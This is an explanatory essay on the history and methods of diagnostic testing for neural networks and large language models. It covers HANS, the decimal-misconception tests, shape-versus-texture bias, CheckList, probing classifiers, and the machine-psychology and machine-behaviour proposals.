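# Why language-based diagnostic tests became the standard way to study large language models

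## Testing a system that was trained, not programmed

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use diagnostic tests to find out how a system does something, or whether it has a certain ability at all, and use other tests to rank systems against one another. Researchers in language processing have used diagnostic tests since at least the 1990s, but much of the interest now lies in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual way to test one is to give it a task in ordinary words and read what it writes back. This was impossible with most earlier systems because they could not take instructions. Why researchers came to rely on this method, and how much its results can support, are both disputed.

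### A known goal and an unknown method

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules. Payroll software deducts the right tax because somebody wrote the tax tables into it, and when it deducts the wrong amount, somebody can read the code and find the faulty line. A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data instead. Its makers choose a structure, now usually a neural network, that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. They also choose the training examples and a training goal, which is to reduce some measure of error. An automatic procedure then changes the weights a little at a time to reduce that error.

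So the makers know the goal exactly and can print out every weight, but they lack a description of the method that the weights add up to. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, examines how one of them adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced the computation inside the network and found that one path estimates the size of the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. The model was neither recalling a memorised table of sums nor carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

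All of these methods give 95, so the answer alone could not show which one the model used. In 2025, tracing the computation inside the network took a few hours of human work even for a prompt of some tens of words, and it captured only a fraction of what the network computed. Researchers can instead choose inputs on which the candidate methods would give different answers. For instance, the longhand procedure would still work on sums too long to have appeared in the training data, but a memorised table would fail.

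### Equal scores, different mistakes

Most tests of learned systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems, and they do not try to separate methods in this way. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled nine tasks in English. In one of them, the system receives two sentences and must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train their system on about 393,000 such pairs with the right answers attached. They then run the finished system on some 20,000 other pairs, whose answers are not public, and upload the results to a website, which calculates the score and the system's place on a leaderboard.

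Test data are kept separate from training data because a system could otherwise score well by memorizing the answers. When test items, or close copies of them, get into the training data, researchers call it contamination, and they can no longer tell from the score whether the system has the ability or just remembers the answers. But a system can also score well on uncontaminated data by using shortcuts. If the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, a shortcut that works on the training pairs will generally work on the test pairs too.

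A diagnostic test has items designed so that different answers point to different abilities or strategies. In a simple example from school mathematics, two systems compare decimal numbers. System L reads the digits after the point as a whole number, so it ranks 4.63 above 4.8 because 63 is more than 8. System S assumes that any number of tenths is more than any number of hundredths, and that any number of hundredths is more than any number of thousandths, so it ranks 5.62 above 5.736.

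Both rules are common among schoolchildren. In *Travelling the Road to Expertise*, Stacey (2005) followed 3,204 Australian pupils using a test of 30 such pairs that told them only to circle the larger number, and classified them by the pattern of their answers rather than their scores. The table shows how the two systems would do on five of the pairs. It also shows the results of real pupils whose tests Steinle and Stacey (2003) classed under the same rules in *Exploring the right, probing questions to uncover decimal misconceptions*.

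| Pair (larger number first) | System L | System S | L pupils correct | S pupils correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 and 4.63 | wrong | right | 4% | 97% |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | right | wrong | 99% | 4% |
| 4.7 and 4.08 | wrong | right | 11% | 98% |
| 4.4502 and 4.45 | right | wrong | 99% | 1% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | right | right | 100% | 90% |

Each system gets three out of five, so a benchmark would give them the same score. Their patterns of answers show that they do not share the same partial grasp of decimals, which a developer who saw only the score could miss. The patterns also predict that system L will go wrong on 0.5 and 0.36 and that system S will not.

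The percentages look cleaner than they should, because Steinle and Stacey grouped the tests by the answers to these and similar items. Interviews give better support, because pupils generally showed the same way of thinking on other decimal problems as they had on the test. Stacey reports an important exception, which is that pupils who got every pair right very often failed on other decimal tasks. The test was therefore better at identifying a wrong method than at confirming a right one, since pupils can compare decimals correctly by filling up the shorter number with zeros, without understanding what the digits stand for.

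It also depended on somebody knowing which wrong methods to look for. Teachers had long known that some pupils take the longer decimal to be the larger. A large British survey in 1985 revealed the opposite rule, which the survey team had not known anybody used. Of the 15-year-olds surveyed, 61% could pick the largest of five decimals but only 37% could pick the smallest, and about a third gave the largest number as the smallest. Writing good items requires some knowledge of the likely methods, and that knowledge comes from earlier items, so tests and theory have to improve together.

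Language models have made mistakes on the same task. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports that models which could solve quite advanced problems still judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. System L would make this mistake, but so would a system that read the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two systems, because both would order every pair the same way. Changing the question might, for example by presenting the numbers as lengths in metres.

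Benchmark scores can hide differences of this kind in trained networks too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language network from Google, on the sentence-pair task from GLUE. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer. On new pairs from the usual source, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a diagnostic dataset, a diagnostic test made up of a fixed set of inputs for systems already trained on a task. Some of its items swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these items ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. Most copies apparently treated a sentence as entailing any other sentence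 made of the same words. Some had learned rather more grammar than others, but their benchmark scores did not show it.

The distinction between performance and diagnostic evaluation is older than large language models. In *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, Hirschman and Thompson separated performance evaluation, which compares similar systems, from diagnostic evaluation, which profiles a system across different types of input. The systems they had in mind included software with an explicit grammar, where a developer who saw failures on relative clauses could check the rules for relative clauses. A learned system has no such rules to check, so researchers have to use the profile as evidence about a method that nobody wrote down.

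Comparison is still the more common aim. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) classed 57% of the papers they surveyed as benchmarking. They classed another 14% as "exploratory", meaning that a result matters only as evidence for or against a hypothesis about the system. They chose the papers for variety, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

### From a score to an ability

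Someone who observes that the system got 60% of the pairs right and concludes that it is poor at arithmetic is making a claim about a construct. A construct is an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or an understanding of decimals. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly with a tape.

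Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The task might not test reasoning if the model has seen the problems before, and a model that reasons well might fail the metric by putting its answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

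One kind of evidence is statistical. Scores on a mathematics benchmark should correlate more strongly with scores on other mathematics benchmarks than with scores on geography trivia. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that if all of them correlate equally well, there is little reason to call what they measure mathematical. They might just measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

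### What "language-based" can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually did. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ of the training text. A token adds nothing to this sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds a lot if the model gave it a very low probability. To write, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in the formula is specific to translation or arithmetic, so any ability a model has in either came from learning to predict text or from later training.

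That later training is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower task or set of examples. McCoy and colleagues used it to get their 100 copies of BERT to judge sentence pairs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A prompt, which is the text a user or researcher gives a language model to respond to, does not change the weights. If the prompt contains an instruction or a few worked examples, the model can often pick up the task from these, which researchers call in-context learning. How well this works may depend heavily on the wording. The search for the prompt and conditions under which a model shows an ability it has is called elicitation.

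"Language-based" is therefore an ambiguous description of a test, because the material, the instruction or the answer can be in language without the others being so. In the BERT experiment, the material was English sentences, but the input contained no instruction to look for entailment. The network had learned the task from hundreds of thousands of examples, and its answer was one of three output categories that the researchers had named. In the decimal test for pupils, by contrast, the material was numbers and the instruction was in words. Pupils answered by drawing a circle in pencil.

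Earlier diagnostic datasets often used language as their material. From here on, "language-based test" means a test in which the researcher also gives the model its task in ordinary language. For example, a researcher can put a sentence pair from the BERT experiment into a prompt and ask whether the first sentence implies the second, then ask the same model to compare decimals, with no training in between. The model usually answers in language too, so it can give reasons, express doubts or refuse, which it cannot do when it must choose among three categories.

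### An explanation from the advocates of machine psychology

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues offer an explanation of the change. Thilo Hagendorff published the first version alone in 2023, proposing that researchers treat LLMs as participants in psychology experiments. According to *New Publication* (2024), a notice from Hagendorff's research group, IRIS3D, a larger team that included researchers from Google DeepMind and TU Munich had rewritten the paper by August 2024.

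They argue that testers of earlier systems knew the task and had to find out how the system solved it. The abilities of LLMs were neither known in advance nor intentionally engineered, so researchers had to find out what a model could do before they could ask how. They had a precedent for studying a machine with unknown behaviour in ethology, the branch of zoology that studies animal behaviour, traditionally by observing it in natural settings. Unlike animals, LLMs can respond to questions and instructions, so researchers could use language to enhance or replace ethology's simpler methods.

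This account is plausible, but it comes from people who were making the case for a new field, and the historical record could contradict it. Some older diagnostic datasets may also have tested for abilities that nobody had trained into the system, which would make the change less sharp than the account suggests. Developers also fine-tune their models to follow instructions and write code, so "not intentionally engineered" can only be partly true. Language-based tests may instead have spread mainly because almost anyone can write a prompt. Burden and colleagues observe that state-of-the-art models now take less technical expertise to use, which has brought psychologists, economists and others into AI evaluation.

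The phrase "enhance or replace" also covers two predictions. If language replaced observation, observation should have declined as models got better at answering questions. If language only enhanced it, observation should have survived and should matter most where a model's written answers poorly predict what it does. The obvious place to test these predictions is research on agents, which are language models that developers set up to take a series of actions with tools or in an environment.

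## Diagnostic datasets for models trained on one task

Researchers built most diagnostic datasets for systems that performed one task, such as naming the object in a photograph or judging whether one sentence entails another. The best-known datasets for neural networks appeared between 2016 and 2020, and their results apply to the networks of those years.

### From a guess to a set of inputs

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe the method in general terms in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. To reduce its training error, for example the sum of squared differences Σ‖yᵢ − g(xᵢ)‖² between the correct answers y and its outputs g(x), a network must learn properties of the input that predict the answer. In a photograph, one such property might be the object's shape. Such a property rarely corresponds to a single pixel, and the network's internal numbers are usually too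 obscure for anyone to identify the property from them.

The researcher first guesses a property hₚ(x) that the network may be using. A person must be able to judge this property by looking, but a program doesn't need to be able to compute it. The researcher then builds inputs on which a network that used the property would answer differently from one that used something else, predicts the answers the property would produce, and compares them with the network's actual answers.

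Ritter and colleagues took their hypothesis from child psychology. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal or white thing, and the linguist cannot tell which from one example. Children learning words have the same problem, and they solve it partly by assuming that a new word applies to things of the same shape, rather than the same colour, texture or size. Psychologists call this the shape bias. They test for it by giving a child an object with an invented name and asking which other objects have that name.

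The network was Inception, which had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each test item had three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork as the main picture (the "probe"), a black tuning fork as the shape match, and a silver guitar capo as the colour match. Inception has no output for an invented name, so the researchers used the numbers in its last layer as a description of each picture and gave the probe the name of the match whose description was closer to the probe's. They defined the shape bias as the proportion of items in which the shape match was closer, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

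They used two sets of pictures. The psychologist Linda Smith supplied photographs of objects from earlier shape-bias experiments, which made ten triples, each on five backgrounds, for 50 in all. One author assembled another 30 triples from Google Image Search in about two days. The shape bias was 0.68 on the first set (34 of 50 triples) and 0.97 on the second (29 of 30). The exact figure for the first set is not very reliable because it is based on only ten groups of objects, but both results suggest a preference for shape over colour.

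Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. The copies classified photographs almost equally well and all ended up favouring shape, but the strength of that preference depended partly on chance, and accuracy did not predict it. On Smith's pictures their shape bias averaged 0.628 with a standard deviation of 0.049, so most would fall between 0.53 and 0.73. The bias also rose and fell within a single network during training. The differences between copies were much larger in the experiment with 100 copies of BERT two years later.

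### Three shortcuts for judging sentence pairs

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used the same approach on pairs of sentences, each a premise followed by a hypothesis. Its dataset, HANS, is the one that later showed differences among the 100 copies of BERT. HANS tests for three shortcuts that would often give the right answer.

A system using the lexical overlap heuristic treats a premise as entailing any sentence made from its words. It would wrongly infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor." The subsequence heuristic covers only unbroken runs of words from the premise, and would wrongly lead a system to infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced." The constituent heuristic narrows this further to complete grammatical units, and would wrongly lead a system to infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept,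 the actor ran."

The authors had good reason to suspect these shortcuts, because they had counted how often each one worked in the training data. Lexical overlap gave the right answer in 2,158 training pairs and the wrong answer in 261. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for subsequences, and 1,004 and 58 for constituents. The 261 exceptions were weak evidence against the lexical overlap shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle those by learning a second shortcut for negation while keeping the first.

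For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails. A program then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the 30 templates. They chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly go together in any order. Otherwise a network could have rejected "The book read the student" because books do not read, without using the grammar of the premise. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each construction the test needed, so that unfamiliar verbs would not explain a failure.

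They tested four networks, all trained on the sentence-pair task from GLUE. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT had learned from a much larger body of text before its training on sentence pairs. The table shows their accuracy on the usual test and on HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

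| Network | Usual test | HANS, shortcut right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT was nearly always right on the HANS examples where the shortcuts worked and nearly always wrong on those where they failed. Its average over the whole dataset would be about 55%, close to chance, but guessing would give about 50% on both kinds of example. The networks also cannot have been answering "entailment" to everything, because that would have scored little more than a third on the usual test.

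The sentences are somewhat awkward, and people find them harder than ordinary pairs. The authors recruited 200 people online and kept the 95 who passed some simple checks. They averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so these shortcuts probably didn't cause their mistakes.

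BERT's accuracy varied with the type of sentence pair, so it was not applying one crude rule throughout. It was right 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but never when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object. It was right 49% of the time on pairs that tested whether "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" means that the doctor resigned, but it never recognised that the lawyer may not have danced either. The 0% on swapped sentences came from a single trained copy of BERT, and other copies could score as high as 66%.

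DA could not have distinguished "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", because it has no information about word order. BERT has that information, and other tests had shown that it could generally tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed BERT's errors mainly to the training data, which did little to teach it to use this information.

They tested this by adding 30,000 pairs built from the same templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and retraining the models. None of the new pairs appeared in HANS. BERT then scored 100% in every category and ESIM at least 99%, and neither did worse on the usual test. SPINN also did well on HANS but dropped from 67.0% to 63.9% on the usual test, and DA dropped from 72.4% to 66.0%.

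A perfect score after such training may only mean that the network has learned the templates. To check, the researchers tested the networks on templates left out of training. BERT got every subject–object swap right without having trained on any. But after training on only invalid passives, it scored 0% on valid ones, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis, which is another shortcut. On a separate dataset of comparisons, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the difficult items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS-like training evidently taught BERT something beyond the templates, though much less than the 100% suggests.

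### Shape against texture

Ritter and colleagues had compared shape with colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared shape with texture and got a very different result. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are image networks that build up their answer from small patches of the picture. They used an image-processing technique called style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted each picture into one of 16 categories.

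Simpler tests had left the question open. The networks did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but they had not been trained on such pictures, so the unfamiliar format could explain the failure. Geirhos and colleagues thought pictures with conflicting cues would look more natural. They also mixed only images that all four of their main networks had classified correctly.

When people gave either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on versions of the ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network chose shape 81% of the time, so changing the training data had changed the strategy, as it did with HANS.

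Later studies raised doubts about what the pictures measured. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, noticed that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which does not happen in experiments with children. They used triples like those of Ritter and colleagues, and as they gradually faded the background to white, every network they tested became more shape-biased. The standard ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 2% to slightly over 50%, and several other networks reached 70–80%. An untrained ResNet-50 also scored as strongly shape-biased, perhaps because objects with the same shape covered the same pixels. But when they moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still favoured shape.

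Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the use of conflicting cues. When texture and shape conflict, a network may follow texture because it is more conspicuous, yet still depend on shape in ordinary photographs. The researchers therefore removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, so the weakness is not inherent to the architecture. Some of the loss may come from the shuffled pictures being unlike anything in the training data, as with the silhouettes.

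The scoring has problems too. The shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it ignores every other answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one which identifies 80% and 20%. They tested a range of CNNs and allowed any ImageNet category as an answer. On average, the networks identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. On a replacement set they built from clearer pictures, the figures were 46% and 63%.

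The original experiment still shows that the networks responded to these pictures very differently from people, but it does not establish that the networks recognise ordinary objects mainly by texture. The criticisms took years to accumulate, and by then many researchers had adopted the pictures as a standard measure.

The design is still in use. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test from psychology, in which the name of one colour appears in ink of another. The models tested, which connect images with text, respond to the word much more often than to the ink colour.

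### Verbs that agree with the wrong noun

The same kind of conflict occurs in grammar, where testing it requires no image processing. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A system that always made the verb agree with the nearest preceding noun would choose "is". This shortcut would give the right verb in most sentences, because that noun is usually the subject.

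*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) trained a small network on 9% of about 1.35 million sentences collected from Wikipedia. The network was an LSTM, a type that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running internal state. It read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time. But a network given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time, so a model could reach 95% accuracy with hardly any grammar.

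The harder sentences showed that the LSTM had learned something better than the suspected shortcut of matching the verb to the most recent noun. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, that shortcut would have been wrong every time, but the LSTM made errors in only 6.5% of sentences with singular subjects and 5.4% of those with plural ones. With four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, its error rate was 17.6%, while that of a network that saw only nouns reached up to 84%. But the LSTM depended heavily on small grammatical words. In sentences with one misleading noun inside a relative clause, its error rate was 25% when a word such as "that" was missing from the start of the clause ("The landmarks this article lists here are…") and 9.9% when it was present.

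Linzen and colleagues also tested language models, which were trained only to predict the next word. These models were not trained specifically on agreement, but a researcher could compare the probabilities they gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. On the harder sentences, their own language model did worse than chance, and they concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn agreement. Later evidence contradicted this conclusion. According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction did well on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

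Later tests often used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with only one being grammatical. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) describes the scoring. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The customer that hates the dancer", and passes if it scores "laughs" higher than "laugh". Researchers can generate any number of such items from a template. The two versions differ only in the verb form, so the difference in score must come from that, although the model might also favour one form because it is more common.

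By 2016, researchers were already testing language models for subject-verb agreement, an ability that nobody had trained into them on purpose. The researchers did not need a written instruction, because choosing between two verb forms is a case of predicting the next word, but they did have to decide in advance to look for agreement. Advocates of machine psychology say that earlier testers knew what their systems had been trained to do, whereas the abilities of LLMs were not designed. That contrast holds for HANS and the image tests, but not for the agreement tests.

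### Working through a list of skills

Other test sets cover many skills at once. GLUE includes a small diagnostic set of sentence pairs. Experts labelled each pair with the knowledge it requires, such as an understanding of negation, so that developers could see which kinds of pair a system got wrong. CLEVR, a dataset from 2017, has questions about computer-generated pictures of simple solids. A program wrote the questions, so it also recorded the steps each one requires, such as counting or comparing sizes.

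*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a procedure for writing tests that is partly borrowed from software engineering. The tester draws up a table with skills in the rows, such as negation or the order of events, and three types of test in the columns. The first type uses simple examples with known answers. In the second, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline should not change how positive the model rates the complaint. In the third, the tester makes a change that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make the model rate it as more positive. The second and third types need no correct labels, so they can use any text.

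Ribeiro and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three failed at least 90% of the time. Versions of BERT and the related model RoBERTa had matched or outperformed people on a benchmark for detecting whether two questions mean the same thing. Yet BERT failed on 98% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?"

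Most of these failures show that a skill is missing without showing what the model does instead, but some tests showed both. The researchers gave a question-answering version of BERT short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the male and female names, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. If the model had merely been ignoring "not", swapping the names should have made no difference, so the pattern suggests a stereotype about who does which job.

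The procedure also seems to help people find faults. In a two-hour experiment with 18 practitioners, those who worked without CheckList wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Those who had its list of skills and its templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 faults. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but a Microsoft team that had already tested its product extensively also found many new faults using CheckList for about five hours.

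### Reading the internal states instead

All of these methods use a system's responses to chosen inputs, whereas a probing classifier uses the system's internal states. The names are easy to confuse because Ritter and colleagues call their test pictures "probe" data, and some researchers call a probing classifier a "diagnostic classifier".

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes the usual procedure. A researcher freezes the weights of a network trained to judge sentence pairs, feeds it new sentences, and records the list of numbers it uses to represent each one. The researcher then trains a second, smaller network to predict some property of the sentence from those numbers, such as whether its main verb is in the past tense. If the second network predicts tense well, the numbers contain information about tense.

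A probing classifier can recover information from a network without showing that the network uses it. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. For one type of network, a probing classifier still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After training on ordinary pairs, the figure was 82.9%. Much of the information came from the word representations that the networks started with. When the researchers gave that type of network random starting representations instead, accuracy fell to about 61%.

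BERT had information about subjects and objects but did not use it when judging HANS sentences with the two swapped. A behavioural test can show that a network fails to use such information, but it may not show whether the network has it. The practical advantage of behavioural tests is that they work on any system that accepts the inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues could test commercial products without access to their internal states, and McCoy and colleagues point out that HANS would work just as well on a program with handwritten rules.

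### What the tester has to know beforehand

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) describes diagnostic sets as testing specific aspects of a system's behaviour "within a predefined NLP [natural language processing] task". The task determines which answers count as mistakes. For example, if a system's task is to judge entailment, it makes a mistake when it says that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor". Researchers need to know what a system can do before they can choose which of these sets to give it.

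Researchers also have to choose the answer format in advance, and this choice can affect the result. GLUE's sentence-pair task has three possible answers, but McCoy and colleagues often could not say whether a pair in HANS was a contradiction or neutral. They merged the two into "non-entailment" and found that how they did so made little difference. The choice mattered more for the conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that ranks "rabbit" first, followed by "cat" and "dog". If the scoring allows only "cat" and "dog", the network's answer counts as "cat". Restricting the categories in this way raised the average accuracy for shape from 4% to 20%.

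Above all, the tester needs to suspect a particular shortcut. McCoy and colleagues could find candidates by searching 392,702 training pairs for cases where a shortcut would work, and Linzen and colleagues could draw on decades of research into agreement errors in people. HANS would not reveal a shortcut based on, say, sentence length, unless length happened to vary with the right answer. A good score therefore rules out, at most, the suspected shortcut. CheckList relaxes this requirement by letting the tester start with a list of skills and look for shortcuts after finding a failure, but someone still has to write the list.

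Systems that answer in words fit this arrangement less well. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the conflict pictures to vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model. When asked to choose from a list of categories, most models had a shape bias between about 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but below the human 96%. The researchers asked for a single letter, but some models replied with the category name or a whole sentence. When they asked for a short description instead, some descriptions mentioned none of the categories. Changing only the prompt shifted one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy.

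## Observing machines as ethologists observe animals

Researchers can use a diagnostic dataset only to look for strategies they already suspect. Ethologists often watch what an animal does in its usual surroundings before deciding what needs explaining. *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2019 by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, proposed studying machines in much the same way. Its 23 authors came from fields as different as robotics, economics and evolutionary biology.

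They pointed out that the people who studied a machine's behaviour were mostly the engineers who had built it, and that they tended to check whether it did its job. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Iyad Rahwan gave an imaginary example of what this could miss. If self-driving cars eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, one manufacturer's cars might still pass every benchmark while killing twice as many pedestrians as the others and far fewer passengers.

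The proposal covers any program that makes decisions, including programs that follow written rules. Rahwan included them because even a simple program that reposts messages can have effects that nobody could foresee from its design, since those effects depend on how people and other programs respond.

### Four questions about a trading program

Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, distinguished four questions about any behaviour: its mechanism, its development, its function and its evolutionary history. The answers can all be true at once. A bird sings as it does both because it learned the song and because of how its species evolved. Rahwan and colleagues adapted all four questions to machines, and several of their examples come from automated trading.

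The mechanism is whatever triggers and produces the decision to sell. Early trading programs followed simple rules, while later ones might estimate the expected return of each possible action. Both kinds could sell at the same moment, so to tell them apart a researcher would need situations in which they would act differently, as with the two ways of comparing decimals.

Development is how this particular program came to behave this way. A programmer may have written the rule, or the program may have learned it from old price data or from the results of its own trades. A program trained to maximise long-term profit can learn peculiar short-term behaviours.

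In biology, a behaviour's function is its contribution to survival and reproduction. For a machine, it is whatever effect keeps the behaviour in use. If a trading program makes money by selling early, the firm will keep it, rivals will copy it, and developers will take the idea to their next employer. The function may have little to do with what the designer intended. A social media site that ranks posts to keep people reading may outcompete other sites, and may also make its users more politically polarised.

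A program's evolutionary history consists of the earlier programs it descends from. Programmers reuse code and methods, so a program may rely on certain signals mainly because they worked in an early successful program. But machines inherit behaviour very differently from animals. A single software update can give millions of cars the same new behaviour overnight.

Diagnostic tests mostly concern mechanism. Rahwan and colleagues thought computer scientists had already learned a lot about mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution. For example, nobody could find out why firms keep using a trading program just by testing it.

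### From one program to a market

The proposal also distinguishes three scales of study: individual machines, groups of machines, and machines together with the people who use them. To study individual machines, researchers can compare one machine's behaviour under different conditions or put several machines in the same condition.

If many trading programs sell when the price falls, each sale can push the price down further and set off more sales. Rahwan and colleagues cite flash crashes, or sudden collapses in market prices, as an unintended result of algorithms interacting. Someone who tested the programs one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. *Human-machine social systems* (2024), which extends this approach, makes the broader point that a group's behaviour does not necessarily follow from what each member does alone. People complicate matters further by trading in the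 same market and adjusting to the programs, which may in turn learn from the resulting prices.

Rahwan and colleagues wanted researchers to run randomised experiments on machines as well as observe them. For example, a researcher could submit the same advertisements to several platforms and compare how each one handles them. Such experiments can be difficult because companies often keep their code and data secret, and a researcher who creates fake accounts to test a platform may break its terms of service and risk legal trouble. An experiment on a system in everyday use could also harm its users.

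### Setting a task without words

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes ethologists from comparative psychologists, who design controlled experiments to find out what animals can do. In a maze with food at the end of each arm, a rat that avoids the arms it has already emptied shows something about its memory. The experimenter never has to explain the task, because the rat wants the food.

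Researchers could test game-playing networks in a similar way. Such a network receives a picture of its surroundings, chooses a movement, and sometimes receives a reward, which is a number. In reinforcement learning, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights so that it collects more reward. Researchers also call these networks agents, but most had no language. Some could follow commands such as "go find the blue balloon", but only after training on similar commands.

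Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a psychology laboratory inside a three-dimensional video game. The network stands in front of a virtual computer screen, starts each trial by looking at a red cross, and answers by looking at one of the objects that appear. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct trial and 0 otherwise. People can do the same experiments using a computer mouse.

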